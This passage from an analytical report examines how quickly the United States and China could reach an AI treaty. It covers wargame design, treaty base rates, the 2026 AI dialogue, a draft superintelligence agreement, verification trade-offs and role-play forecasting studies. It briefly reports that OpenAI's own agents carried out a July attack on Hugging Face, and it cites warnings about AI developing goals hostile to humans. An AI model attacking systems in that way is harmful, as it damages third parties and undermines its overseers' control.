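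### What makes agreement harder in a game

Governments can prepare for negotiations in ways that players usually can't. Officials may have discussed a problem privately for years, through channels their leaders can deny. They may have a draft treaty ready, and experienced negotiators know which objections are serious and which are for show. Players without that preparation have to come up with the treaty during the exercise as well as agree to it.

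Short sessions can also prevent a deal that real negotiators would reach. At Lausanne, the diplomats settled all four questions about the straits, but 8 of the 30 student groups that simulated the talks did not. Some of those groups might have succeeded with an extra hour, since there is no sign that their positions were irreconcilable.

Players also know roughly when the session will end, while governments don't know when their rivalry will. Abraham and colleagues explain why this matters when countries face the same prisoner's dilemma several times. If both sides know which round is the last, they race in it, because nobody can punish cheating afterwards. Since they expect this, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning leads back to the first round. If nobody knows when the rounds will end, the fear of future punishment can keep both sides cooperating,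 provided they care enough about the future.

AGI could also end the contest at any time, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which it may arrive in any round. Here *p* is the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. *C* is what a country earns from a round without AGI if both hold back, and *F* is what it earns if it accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

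((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Before the briefing in the example, racing had a net advantage of 10 points. Holding back must earn about 1.1 points more per round than accelerating alone would if there is a 90 per cent chance that AGI does not arrive in a round, and 10 points more if that chance is only 50 per cent. An organiser who sets the story just before AGI therefore makes restraint harder to sustain than it would be for governments with more time. If AGI really is that close, the scenario is accurate, not biased.

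Repeated rounds do not encourage cooperation in every model. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a contest in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could appear when the model also includes growing dangers to everyone, such as misuse of AGI. Wargame organisers similarly choose what to include when they list the moves available to players. Players are more likely to sabotage each other if sabotage is on the list, and this may make agreement less likely.

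Scoring can also determine whether players cooperate. If only the winner scores, B in the example falls from 20 points to zero, and the advantage of accelerating alone, before counting the danger, rises from 20 points to 25. Players who put the danger at 22 points could have cooperated under the old scoring, but under the new scoring they will race regardless of what they expect their rival to do.

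Some players also enjoy betrayal, as the China player in the Singapore game seems to have done, and war can be entertaining too. In *The Endgame*, the United States and China went to war early, even though the players had gathered to explore the dangers of AI. The designer worries that including only two states may presuppose a conflict between them, and would prefer several powers whose alliances can change. Phoenix originally included the European Union, which was dropped because its players had too little to do.

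### Which effects have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested only a few of these effects directly, and none of those tests involved AI games.

| Feature of the game | Probable effect on agreement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline, with nobody to answer to | More | Mosterd and Rutte's experiment, with different payoffs from an AI race |
| Organisers who aim for agreement | More | World Climate's own instructions, but no comparison with neutral ones |
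| A briefing about shared danger | More | The RAND model and World Climate sessions without a comparison group |
| Friendly talks in one room | Faster, perhaps not more | Beriker and Druckman's student groups |
| Players who already worry about AI | More | The players' backgrounds are known, but their effect is not |
| Verification that always works | More | The RAND model's logic |
| Vague text | More at first, then more breakdowns | The Singapore game |
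| Free concessions | Uncertain | Only plausible |
| Scoring that rewards one winner | Less | The RAND model and the few agreements in Intelligence Rising |
| A known final turn | Less | The theory of repeated games |
| No drafts, back channels or diplomats | Less | Only plausible |
| Players who enjoy betrayal | Less | Individual accounts |

Nobody knows how large most of these effects are, so they can't be added up. Their net effect will also differ between games. World Climate has a common target, lets players try again if they miss it, and can finish once they succeed, so it should produce more agreement than real negotiations. In Intelligence Rising, where agreements were few, the scoring and the late start of negotiations seem to have outweighed many players' sympathy for AI safety.

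An AI game could test the effect with the best evidence. Organisers would run the same crisis with short and long deadlines. In half the sessions, negotiators could sign whatever they liked, and in the other half a separate group of players would have to approve the text. If the results followed Mosterd and Rutte's pattern, a short deadline would produce more deals where no approval was needed and fewer where it was. This would be a good reason to distrust quick agreements between players who answer to nobody, because the same time pressure would probably make real governments less likely to agree.

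## How quickly have states made treaties after a shock?

Estimating how fast governments could agree on an AI treaty requires evidence from real diplomacy, and there is little so far. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither limits what anyone may build, and in early December it was unclear whether either was operating.

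Treaties on other subjects offer more cases. But a forecaster can easily overestimate how quickly states make treaties after a shock by counting from too late a date or leaving out crises that led to no treaty.

### When the clock starts

How quickly states made a treaty depends on which two of four dates are compared: the shock, the start of talks, the signature and the entry into force. The Lausanne conference, which the student negotiators replayed, finished eight months after it opened. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force three decades after states began to sign it. A forecast of a rapid treaty needs the time from a sudden shock to a signature, which neither figure measures.

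The start of talks is the easiest date to get wrong. Suppose experts from rival states spend five years drafting a treaty, a laboratory accident happens in March, and the states sign in November. The accident only prompted them to finish, so counting eight months from March would leave out the five years of drafting. A similar accident in a field without a draft might not lead to a treaty for years.

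The 1963 hotline agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of the same year and the 1986 convention on notifying other states of a nuclear accident are each useful precedents for a quick AI treaty only if their negotiators were in a position similar to that of AI negotiators. To judge this, a forecaster needs to know how much draft text and expertise the governments already had when the fast phase began, and how much they gave up by signing. A state can agree to report accidents without giving up the activity that causes them, but to limit AI training it would have to stop companies from doing something they want to do.

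### Shocks that led nowhere

A list of treaties leaves out every shock that produced none. Suppose 25 crises gave rival powers a reason to negotiate, five led to a treaty, and the rivals signed four of those treaties within a year. Someone who looks only at the treaties will find that 80 per cent were rapid. But the base rate, meaning how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases, is 16 per cent, because only four of the 25 crises led to a rapid treaty.

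The result also depends on what counts as a crisis. A forecaster who includes every serious cyberattack may find hundreds of cases and almost no treaties, while one who includes only disasters that killed many people may find just a handful of cases. The forecaster should choose the definition before looking at the outcomes, because it is tempting to remember a crisis as serious when a treaty followed it.

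Recent cases need their own category. As of December 2026, the attack on Hugging Face cannot yet be counted as a success or a failure, because rivals could still sign a treaty within a year of it, by July 2027.

A short run of failures leaves the true chance of a treaty very uncertain. Suppose there were five comparable AI incidents and no treaty within a year of any of them. If the true chance of a treaty were 45 per cent each time, this would happen about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a few cases, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. Here it gives a 1/7 chance, or about 14 per cent, of a treaty within a year of the next incident.

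### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the US held their first AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網 (United Daily News), reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the dialogue.

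President Xi Jinping was visiting the United States that week. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that by the end of the visit the two sides had agreed to establish the dialogue and the incident channel. Each government then published its own version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" a dialogue on "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and would next meet "by November". The Chinese State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish a dialogue on AI and would next meet in November.

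These differences hardly matter for a series of meetings. But if a treaty limited AI, lawyers would have to settle whether "super intelligence" covered all AI or only systems far more capable than people, because the answer could decide which companies had to stop work.

According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to establish the channel, much as the White House had said in September. United Daily News reported that the governments had set the next session for 27 November.

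Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump went further and said the two would do "some joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

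The Chinese government's account was more cautious. The Centrum.cz article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from the Czech portal, reports that China's Foreign Ministry spoke of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that the military understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

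The military understanding also had a precedent. In November 2024, according to Centrum.cz, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 understanding covers more kinds of military action, but it came two years later, under a different American president.

By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post. The article adds that Bessent and He did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

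| Step | Date in 2026 | Stage of a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| First AI dialogue, held during trade talks | September, before the 24th | Early talks |
| Agreement to establish a dialogue and an incident channel | 25–26 September | Political declaration, in two parallel versions |
| Understanding on human control of major military operations | 19 November | Spoken understanding that Bessent described |
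| Promise of "joint guardrails" | 20 November | Statement of intent by Trump |
| Second AI dialogue | Planned for 27 November | Talks, if they took place |

All of these steps fall at or before the first stage of a treaty, the political declaration. A game would reach about the same point if two teams told the facilitator that they had agreed to share warnings. The September announcement is therefore evidence that rivals can make a limited declaration about AI while they compete over it, but it does not count as a rapid treaty.

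The rivalry continued. AsiaOne reports that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department took steps to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

Holding the dialogue within trade talks helps because senior officials already meet there, but it may expose the dialogue to quarrels about tariffs. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

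### Did the summer's incidents bring the two sides together?

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, and the White House announced the incident channel 71 days later. These dates alone do not show that the attack led the two rivals to set up the channel.

The dates fit that story but do not prove it. Washington and Beijing had reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons two years earlier, and they already had a trade forum where they could discuss AI. A state visit also gives both governments a reason to announce something. The two September texts that ChinaTechNews.com quotes mention exchanging views on risks and benefits, but they do not give any incident as the reason.

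Documents could settle the question. If officials had proposed the channel before July, the attack did not give them the idea, though it may have made them act sooner. If the proposal first appeared in a late-July memo that cited the attack, there would be much stronger reason to think the attack led to the channel. Without such evidence, a forecaster should not count the channel as an agreement caused by a shock.

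The same caution applies to the exercises. The channel would fill part of the gap that frustrated members of Congress in the Taiwan war game, but this does not mean the game led to it.

### A channel with little to carry

A government can report through an incident channel only what it knows. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that American and Chinese AI companies do not currently give their governments the information the channel would need.

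No US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September does not require them to report to regulators and sets no reporting deadlines. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it is not a regulator, so somebody else would have to make its recommendations enforceable.

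The main US agency for testing AI is also short of money. Lee and Hedlin put its annual budget at $15 million, about a sixth of its British counterpart's, although American developers released 59 notable models in the year they cite and British developers released one.

The Chinese government faces fewer political obstacles and has already ordered safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But it has no single specialised agency for AI safety, and the internet regulator, two ministries, the national planning commission and other bodies share the work. An American official who received a warning through the channel might not know which of them had checked it.

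The two governments also need a common definition of an incident. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that they should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report, according to Free Press Journal. The July attack shows why this is difficult. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own agents, so a three-day deadline for reporting an AI incident could have fallen on 14 July or 23 July, depending on whether it ran from the attack or from the discovery that AI was behind it.

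TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. In a swarm attack with 500 drones, confirming each strike would take 500 human decisions instead of one.

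Lee and Hedlin expect both countries to need a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. Even the channel, which requires no one to stop building anything, depends on new laws, staff and definitions.

### What a treaty on superintelligence would have to settle

A treaty to hold back superintelligence would raise harder questions, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI try to answer with a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a halt that would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. The whole design reflects MIRI's view that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that nearly every other country would eventually join.

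The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses and counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI.

| What the parties must settle | Answer by Scher and colleagues | A likely source of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The size of training runs | A ban above 10²⁴ operations, and approval and monitoring above 10²² | Companies have already trained larger models |
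| Who may hold chips | No more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | Governments must find chips that companies have already sold |
| Research | A ban on work that advances towards superintelligence or weakens verification | The same methods may improve ordinary products |
| Inspection | Physical access to chips at first, alongside each government's own intelligence | Inspectors may learn commercial and military secrets |
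| Control | An executive council that starts with the United States and China | Other states must obey rules that two powers can change |
| Other countries | Security, access to permitted AI and, if necessary, sanctions | Some states may ask for more, or refuse |

The limit on training would be strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a public Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the level at which the ban would begin. A company could keep using such a model but could not train another like it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a training run it takes to produce a dangerous system, and they expect negotiators to revisit the number.

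The limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each H100 carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a secret group of 16 chips would need about a week to reach the monitored level of 10²² operations, but about two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴. A government that hid 24 such groups and could link them efficiently would reach the banned level in a month. The treaty therefore depends on finding most of the world's chips, which Scher and colleagues would do using sales records, electricity use, inspections at short notice, whistleblowers and spies.

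Better methods would gradually weaken a fixed limit. If developers needed half as many operations each year for the same result, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10²⁴ today, twice the figure for DeepSeek-R1. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. Negotiators may find that restriction the hardest part to define, because an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre.

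How long a quick agreement stays useful also depends on how many countries join it. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, developers in another country would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. So the two powers could sign within a year and still have most of the diplomacy left to do with other countries.

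Scher and colleagues acknowledge what the United States would lose under the agreement, including its lead in AI and some of the benefits of better systems. They also acknowledge that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more. Readers who think superintelligence is distant, or fairly easy to control, will consider these losses and risks much too great.

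### Inspections that reveal too much

Verification may be the hardest item on the list. The basic problem, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, is that inspection intrusive enough to reassure one side can expose the other. An American inspector who could tell exactly what a Chinese data centre was computing might also learn about Chinese weapons, codes or trade secrets.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can prevent a treaty that both sides want. Suppose China would gain 40 points by cheating successfully and lose 10 if the United States caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is above 80 per cent, because at 80 per cent the expected loss (0.8 × 10) equals the expected gain (0.2 × 40). The United States will not sign unless inspections would catch cheating more than 80 per cent of the time. China values a treaty that both sides keep at 20 points,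 so it will not sign if inspections that good would expose secrets worth more than that to it.

| Method of inspection | Chance of catching China | Cost to China in exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity records and satellite images | 30% | 2 points |
| Inspectors with full access to the chips | 90% | 25 points |
| Tamper-resistant monitors built into the chips | 85% | 10 points |

The United States rejects the first method and China rejects the second. If these were the only two, there would be no treaty, although both governments would be better off with one that everyone complied with. The third method makes a deal possible.

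The problem may be especially bad for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone" (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania). Nuclear programmes need facilities that outsiders can observe and that have few other uses, but military and civilian AI are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that inspectors would need access to both military and economic secrets.

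Advanced AI also has observable facilities. Scher and colleagues point out that training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that few companies make them. This helps inspectors find the chips but not learn what they are being used for, since the same data centre could be used to run a hospital's chatbot and, hours later, to plan missile strikes.

Technology could also ease the trade-off. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop monitors like those in the third row of the table, which would allow more uses of the chips with fewer visits. But they expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first. A treaty signed soon after a shock would begin with the most intrusive inspections because nobody would have had time to develop the monitors.

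Fear could also change the calculation. If a disaster convinced Chinese leaders that the treaty was worth 30 points instead of 20, they would accept full access despite losing 25 points from it. This is perhaps the best argument that a shock could speed up a treaty. The argument holds only if the shock raises the value of restraint more than the value of secrecy, and a cyberattack that each side suspects the other of launching might raise the value of secrecy more.

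Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware, instead of trying to control AI as a whole. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to profitable markets. The cartel could start without every country's consent, so it might be quicker to set up than a universal treaty. But it would not stop a company from training a dangerous civilian model, so it would do little about the risk that most worries Scher and colleagues.

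### A draft without a government behind it

Like the European officials, Scher and colleagues want to prepare for a crisis. They include the full text of an example agreement and a series of stages leading up to it, so that leaders have something to negotiate over once they decide to act. They say the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

A draft saves less time when no government wrote it. American and Chinese officials have not bargained over the limits in this one, and neither side knows which limits the other would refuse. Negotiators would learn much more about what both sides might accept from a text that the two governments had already argued over for two years, even without success.

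Public positions in late 2026 were generally far from supporting a halt. At the Shenzhen summit, according to VOA, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" or attempt to "control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also said people had to be careful with it. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari did want to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Gao Wen, who advises the Chinese government on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that "Development is paramount", Free Press Journal reports.

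There were some signs that positions in China were shifting. Gao would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and many Western researchers fear similar systems. An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. A narrow agreement on systems that modify themselves might suit both governments better than a limit on all large training runs, but they would still have to define these systems and find a way to inspect them.

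Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. He wants people to work out such scenarios before something terrible happens. Exercises could help by letting officials test a proposed definition of "incident" or "human control" against dozens of imagined cases. Finding a definition's weak points now would leave negotiators with less to do after a real disaster.

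## Have wargames and role-play predicted real decisions?

Officials can use a game to find weak points in a treaty clause even if the game doesn't predict real decisions. But anyone who takes an agreement between players as a sign that governments would agree needs evidence that role-players tend to make the same decisions as the real parties later do.

There is some evidence that role-play can predict real decisions. In a series of experiments on pay disputes, company quarrels and one confrontation between Iraq and Syria, groups of students who acted out a conflict reached the real decision about 60% of the time, twice as often as people who only read about it. But none of the conflicts was about a treaty on a new technology, and the experimenters did not score how well role-players predicted how long a decision would take.

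### Acting out a real dispute

*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared three ways of predicting what people in a conflict will decide. One of its six cases was a strike by nurses angry that management had offered them a much smaller pay rise than it had given intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Groups of five acted it out as two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. Each person read about their own role before reading about the dispute. They wore name badges, held private meetings and could improvise as long as they stayed in character. If they had not settled within 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator's help, because employment law had put the real parties in a similar position.

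At the end, each player marked which decision on a printed list matched what the group had agreed. Players whose group ran out of time marked what they thought would have happened next. Green counted a result as accurate if the real nurses and managers had made the same decision, and 18 of the 22 groups got it right.

Other people read the same material and chose from the same list without role-playing. Most were students, who used what Green calls unaided judgement. The rest were specialists in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Averaged across the six cases, the role-players were right 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Random guessing would have been right 27 per cent of the time.

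In one of the six cases, about a drug company's board, nobody played the other side, and the game theorists did better than the role-players. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, left this case out and added three new ones. The table gives the percentage of accurate forecasts for the remaining five cases and the three new ones.

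| Conflict | Guessing | Reading only | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand financial support from the state | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players want a share of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| An appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| A telephone company resists a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel managers disagree about buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
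| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria approach war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Taking the most common result from several role-playing groups was more accurate than relying on one group. That result was right in seven of the eight conflicts. The exception was the artists' protest, in which the Dutch government gave in. Only four of the 14 groups predicted this. The most common prediction was close but wrong, and running another 50 groups probably wouldn't have changed it.

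The Euphrates case is the only one between governments. In 1975 Syria was filling the reservoir behind a dam it had built across the river, which reduced the water reaching Iraq. Troops were massing on the border when Saudi Arabia called the two sides together. Iraq could declare war or bomb the dam, or Syria could release more water. Nine of the ten student groups ended with Syria releasing water, as it did in reality.

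So role-players can predict a peaceful settlement between armed rivals. But students who preferred peace would also have got this case right, and Green had no similar dispute that ended in war to compare it with. The football case is some evidence that his students were not just agreeable, because six of the ten groups correctly predicted a strike lasting at least half the season.

J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School collected much of the earlier data that Green used. In *Role Playing* (2001), he expects role-playing to have the greatest advantage when two parties are in conflict and face a large change, because experts then have little experience to go on. The rivalry between the US and China over AI seems to fit that description well.

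The advantage may disappear when there are many parties. Armstrong describes mock conventions that students at Washington and Lee University held to predict presidential nominees. From 1936, when opinion polls became available for comparison, the students picked the right nominee 8 of 12 times, as often as the polls did. A treaty that also needed the consent of AI companies, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the US Senate might resemble a nominating convention more than a dispute over a dam.

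### Doubts about the experiments

*Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) answers several objections that reviewers raised to Green's first paper. Armstrong was not a neutral judge, because he had supplied data and had told Green in advance, with the journal editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to substantive concerns. He did suggest that someone who believed in game theory should repeat the work. In 2005 Green still knew of no studies besides his own and Armstrong's that compared the methods in this way.

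One objection was that researchers like surprising cases. If Green had chosen conflicts for their surprising outcomes, people who only read about them would look worse at predicting decisions than they usually are. Armstrong checked whether role-play had a bigger advantage in the hard cases than in the easy ones. Role-play cut errors by 50 per cent in the three hardest and 48 per cent in the three easiest, so he saw no sign of bias. But this only compares cases that Green had already chosen, so it cannot show whether the whole set was unusually surprising.

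The set is also small. If the eight conflicts were a random sample, getting seven right would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 47 per cent to more than 99 per cent. More groups of students would reduce the uncertainty about each conflict but not about conflicts in general.

For six of the eight conflicts, someone compiled the list of possible decisions after the real parties had decided. A person who knows the real decision may describe it more carefully than the alternatives. All three methods used the same list, so this should not favour role-play over the others. If the wording had given the answer away, the unaided judges should have done better than 31 per cent. Still, an AI forecaster has to write the list without knowing the real decision, and may leave it out.

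The lists of options were also rather coarse. Green asked five people to rate how well each option described what had really happened. In the nurses, pay grade and Euphrates cases, most raters thought no option was a complete match. One rater pointed out that the "correct" Euphrates option implied that Iraq would get enough water, which the real decision did not promise. A game could similarly correctly predict that the United States and China would limit training runs but get the limit wrong by a factor of a hundred.

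Some commentators argued that game theory might suit other kinds of conflict better. Green (2002), in *Embroiled in a conflict*, replied that their concerns did not threaten his conclusions, and he chose the three later cases to match the kinds that game theorists had written about. Role-play was still more accurate in all three. But he found no evidence that the game theorists had built formal models for any of the conflicts, so he tested their judgement more than their mathematics. For someone assessing AI games, the poor results of people who only read about a conflict matter more, since most commentary on what Beijing will do comes from such people.

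### Thinking about a role is not enough

Imagining a conflict from each side takes less effort than acting it out, but in one study it predicted decisions much less accurately. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, tested it on nine conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduate students at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year university students to think about how each party would see the situation and then predict the decision. The naval students were right 31 per cent of the time and the university students 33 per cent. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. In one version of the abstract the result is described as a lack of improvement, and in another as a small improvement. When groups of novices acted out the same conflicts, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

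The difference probably comes from the exchange of offers and refusals. Role-players learn each side's reactions by talking to each other, while a person working alone has to guess how the other side will react, then how they themselves would respond, and so on.

This is a reason to be careful with exercises that have only one team. In RAND's sessions on AGI, every player advised the American president, so their beliefs about Beijing came from imagining it. Judging by Green and Armstrong's results, such beliefs may be little better than guesses, even when the players are officials. A separate Chinese team at least lets the two sides respond to each other, though the players on that team may still misjudge what Beijing wants.

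Expertise did not help forecasters much either. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compares 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices for eight conflicts. The experts were only a little better than the novices, and experts with more experience did no better than those with less.

In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green reports that forecasters who worked systematically from similar past conflicts were right 45 per cent of the time, compared with about a third for experts who used no formal method and 62 per cent for role-play. So an estimate based on the history of arms control treaties, despite its problems, may be a better starting point than a specialist's intuition about Xi Jinping.

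### How an AI treaty differs from a pay dispute

Saudi Arabia had already arranged talks over the Euphrates dispute when Green's students began role-playing it, so the students only had to predict how the talks would end. Someone forecasting an AI treaty also has to estimate whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate seriously at all, and a game that puts both teams in one room doesn't test that.

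Green's students also worked from factual descriptions, which people who knew the disputes wrote from news reports, interviews and documentaries. The organisers of an AI exercise have to invent who owns the best system, what it can do and how frightened the president is. The players might respond as real leaders would and still fail to predict real decisions, because the real situation turns out differently.

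Most of the experiments asked for a single decision, such as whether to strike or whether to buy a steel plant. A treaty takes a series of decisions: to open talks, accept inspections, settle the limits, sign and ratify. If role-players were right 62 per cent of the time at each of these five steps, and each prediction was independent of the others, they would get the whole series right about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵). They could do better at predicting whether governments will reach any treaty, because there are several routes to one. But a game's account of exactly how a treaty came about is very unlikely to match events.

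Another gap is that Green scored what the players decided but not how fast they decided it, so even his best results are no evidence that a quick agreement in a game means a quick agreement between states. One of his comparisons suggests that groups can reach the same decision at different speeds. Most groups in the nurses' dispute took between 45 minutes and an hour. Two groups of people with relevant experience, such as union negotiators, managers and professional mediators, were still talking after an hour and a half, when Green stopped them. Both groups then chose the correct decision from the list. Two groups are too few to prove much, but if experienced diplomats also take longer to reach the same result, a game among students could correctly predict the terms of an AI deal and greatly underestimate the time needed to reach it.

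### Vietnam, the Gulf and a pandemic

People who defend wargames as predictions cite famous games more often than experiments. Three American exercises come up especially often, and for each it helps to separate what the players found, what officials did about it, and what happened later.

The first concerned Vietnam. Armstrong relays the journalist David Halberstam's account of high-ranking officers who used role-play to test the bombing of North Vietnam, almost certainly in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 1964 Sigma games. The players found that limited bombing would fail to achieve American aims, that unlimited bombing had some military advantages, and that not bombing was the best option. President Johnson chose limited bombing anyway and began a sustained campaign in March 1965. The campaign did not make North Vietnam give up, and by 1968 the United States had more than half a million troops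 in South Vietnam.

The players were right that limited bombing would fail. Nobody can check their view that no bombing would have been better, because Johnson chose to bomb. George Ball, a senior State Department official, also argued against escalation in 1964, so a game was not the only way to foresee the failure. By the time Halberstam published his account in 1972, readers knew how the bombing had gone, and a game that had favoured it would have made a much less striking story.

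In Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week exercise with more than 13,000 participants, American forces fought an unnamed power in the Persian Gulf. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid electronic eavesdropping, and his simulated attack with missiles and swarms of small boats sank 16 American ships. The organisers refloated the ships, restarted the exercise and restricted what Van Riper could do. He gave up his command in protest, and the American side won. The organisers had a practical reason to restart, because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the rest of the programme, but they also claimed that the exercise had validated their new ideas about warfare.

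The United States invaded Iraq seven months later. Iraq did not sink the fleet, and Baghdad fell in about three weeks, much as the second half of the exercise might have suggested. But irregular fighters gave the Americans more trouble than planners had expected, and an American general said during the invasion that the enemy was different from the one in their wargames. Because the exercise had two opposite endings, one of them was likely to resemble later events, and someone could cite either Van Riper's low-technology ambush or the official victory as a successful prediction.

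The US health department's Crimson Contagion exercise, which ran from January to August 2019, simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Federal agencies and a dozen states took part. They found that nobody was sure who was in charge, that money would run short and that the country could not quickly make enough masks and other supplies. Officials had a draft report on these problems in October, about three months before doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19. The government had fixed few of the problems by then, and the same ones hampered the real response.

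The players' findings in Crimson Contagion were accurate and useful, but the organisers had put the pandemic in the scenario themselves. They chose flu, while the real disease came from a coronavirus. Their scenario had 586,000 Americans dying, but COVID-19 killed more than a million. So Crimson Contagion is good evidence that an exercise can expose gaps in a plan, but not that it can predict which crisis comes next.

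People also remember these three games because of what happened afterward, so they are a biased sample, much as a list of treaties leaves out the crises that produced none. If 100 games each produced five striking warnings and only one warning in 20 came true, journalists and practitioners would still have 25 successes to retell.

Green begins his 2002 paper with an example from Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company whose executives acted out how rival generators would behave in a new market. The executives ignored the results because they differed so much from what they believed, but a manager later said that the role-play had foretold the future. The manager may well have been right, but a company whose role-play had been wrong would have had little reason to tell Green about it.

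Estimating how often wargames predict correctly requires a sample chosen without regard to whether the games came true. Curry (2020), in *Professional wargaming*, examined a sample of declassified games, from British War Office rules of 1896 to recent games about Ukraine, and found significant errors. He concludes that current games about future wars probably have similar flaws, but he still considers them invaluable.

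Some wargame predictions may look wrong only because governments acted on them. Suppose players warn that two countries will go to war by accident because their leaders cannot talk. If the governments then install a telephone line, the war may never happen, and a simple count of hits and misses would treat the warning as a miss.

### Do leaders play like students?

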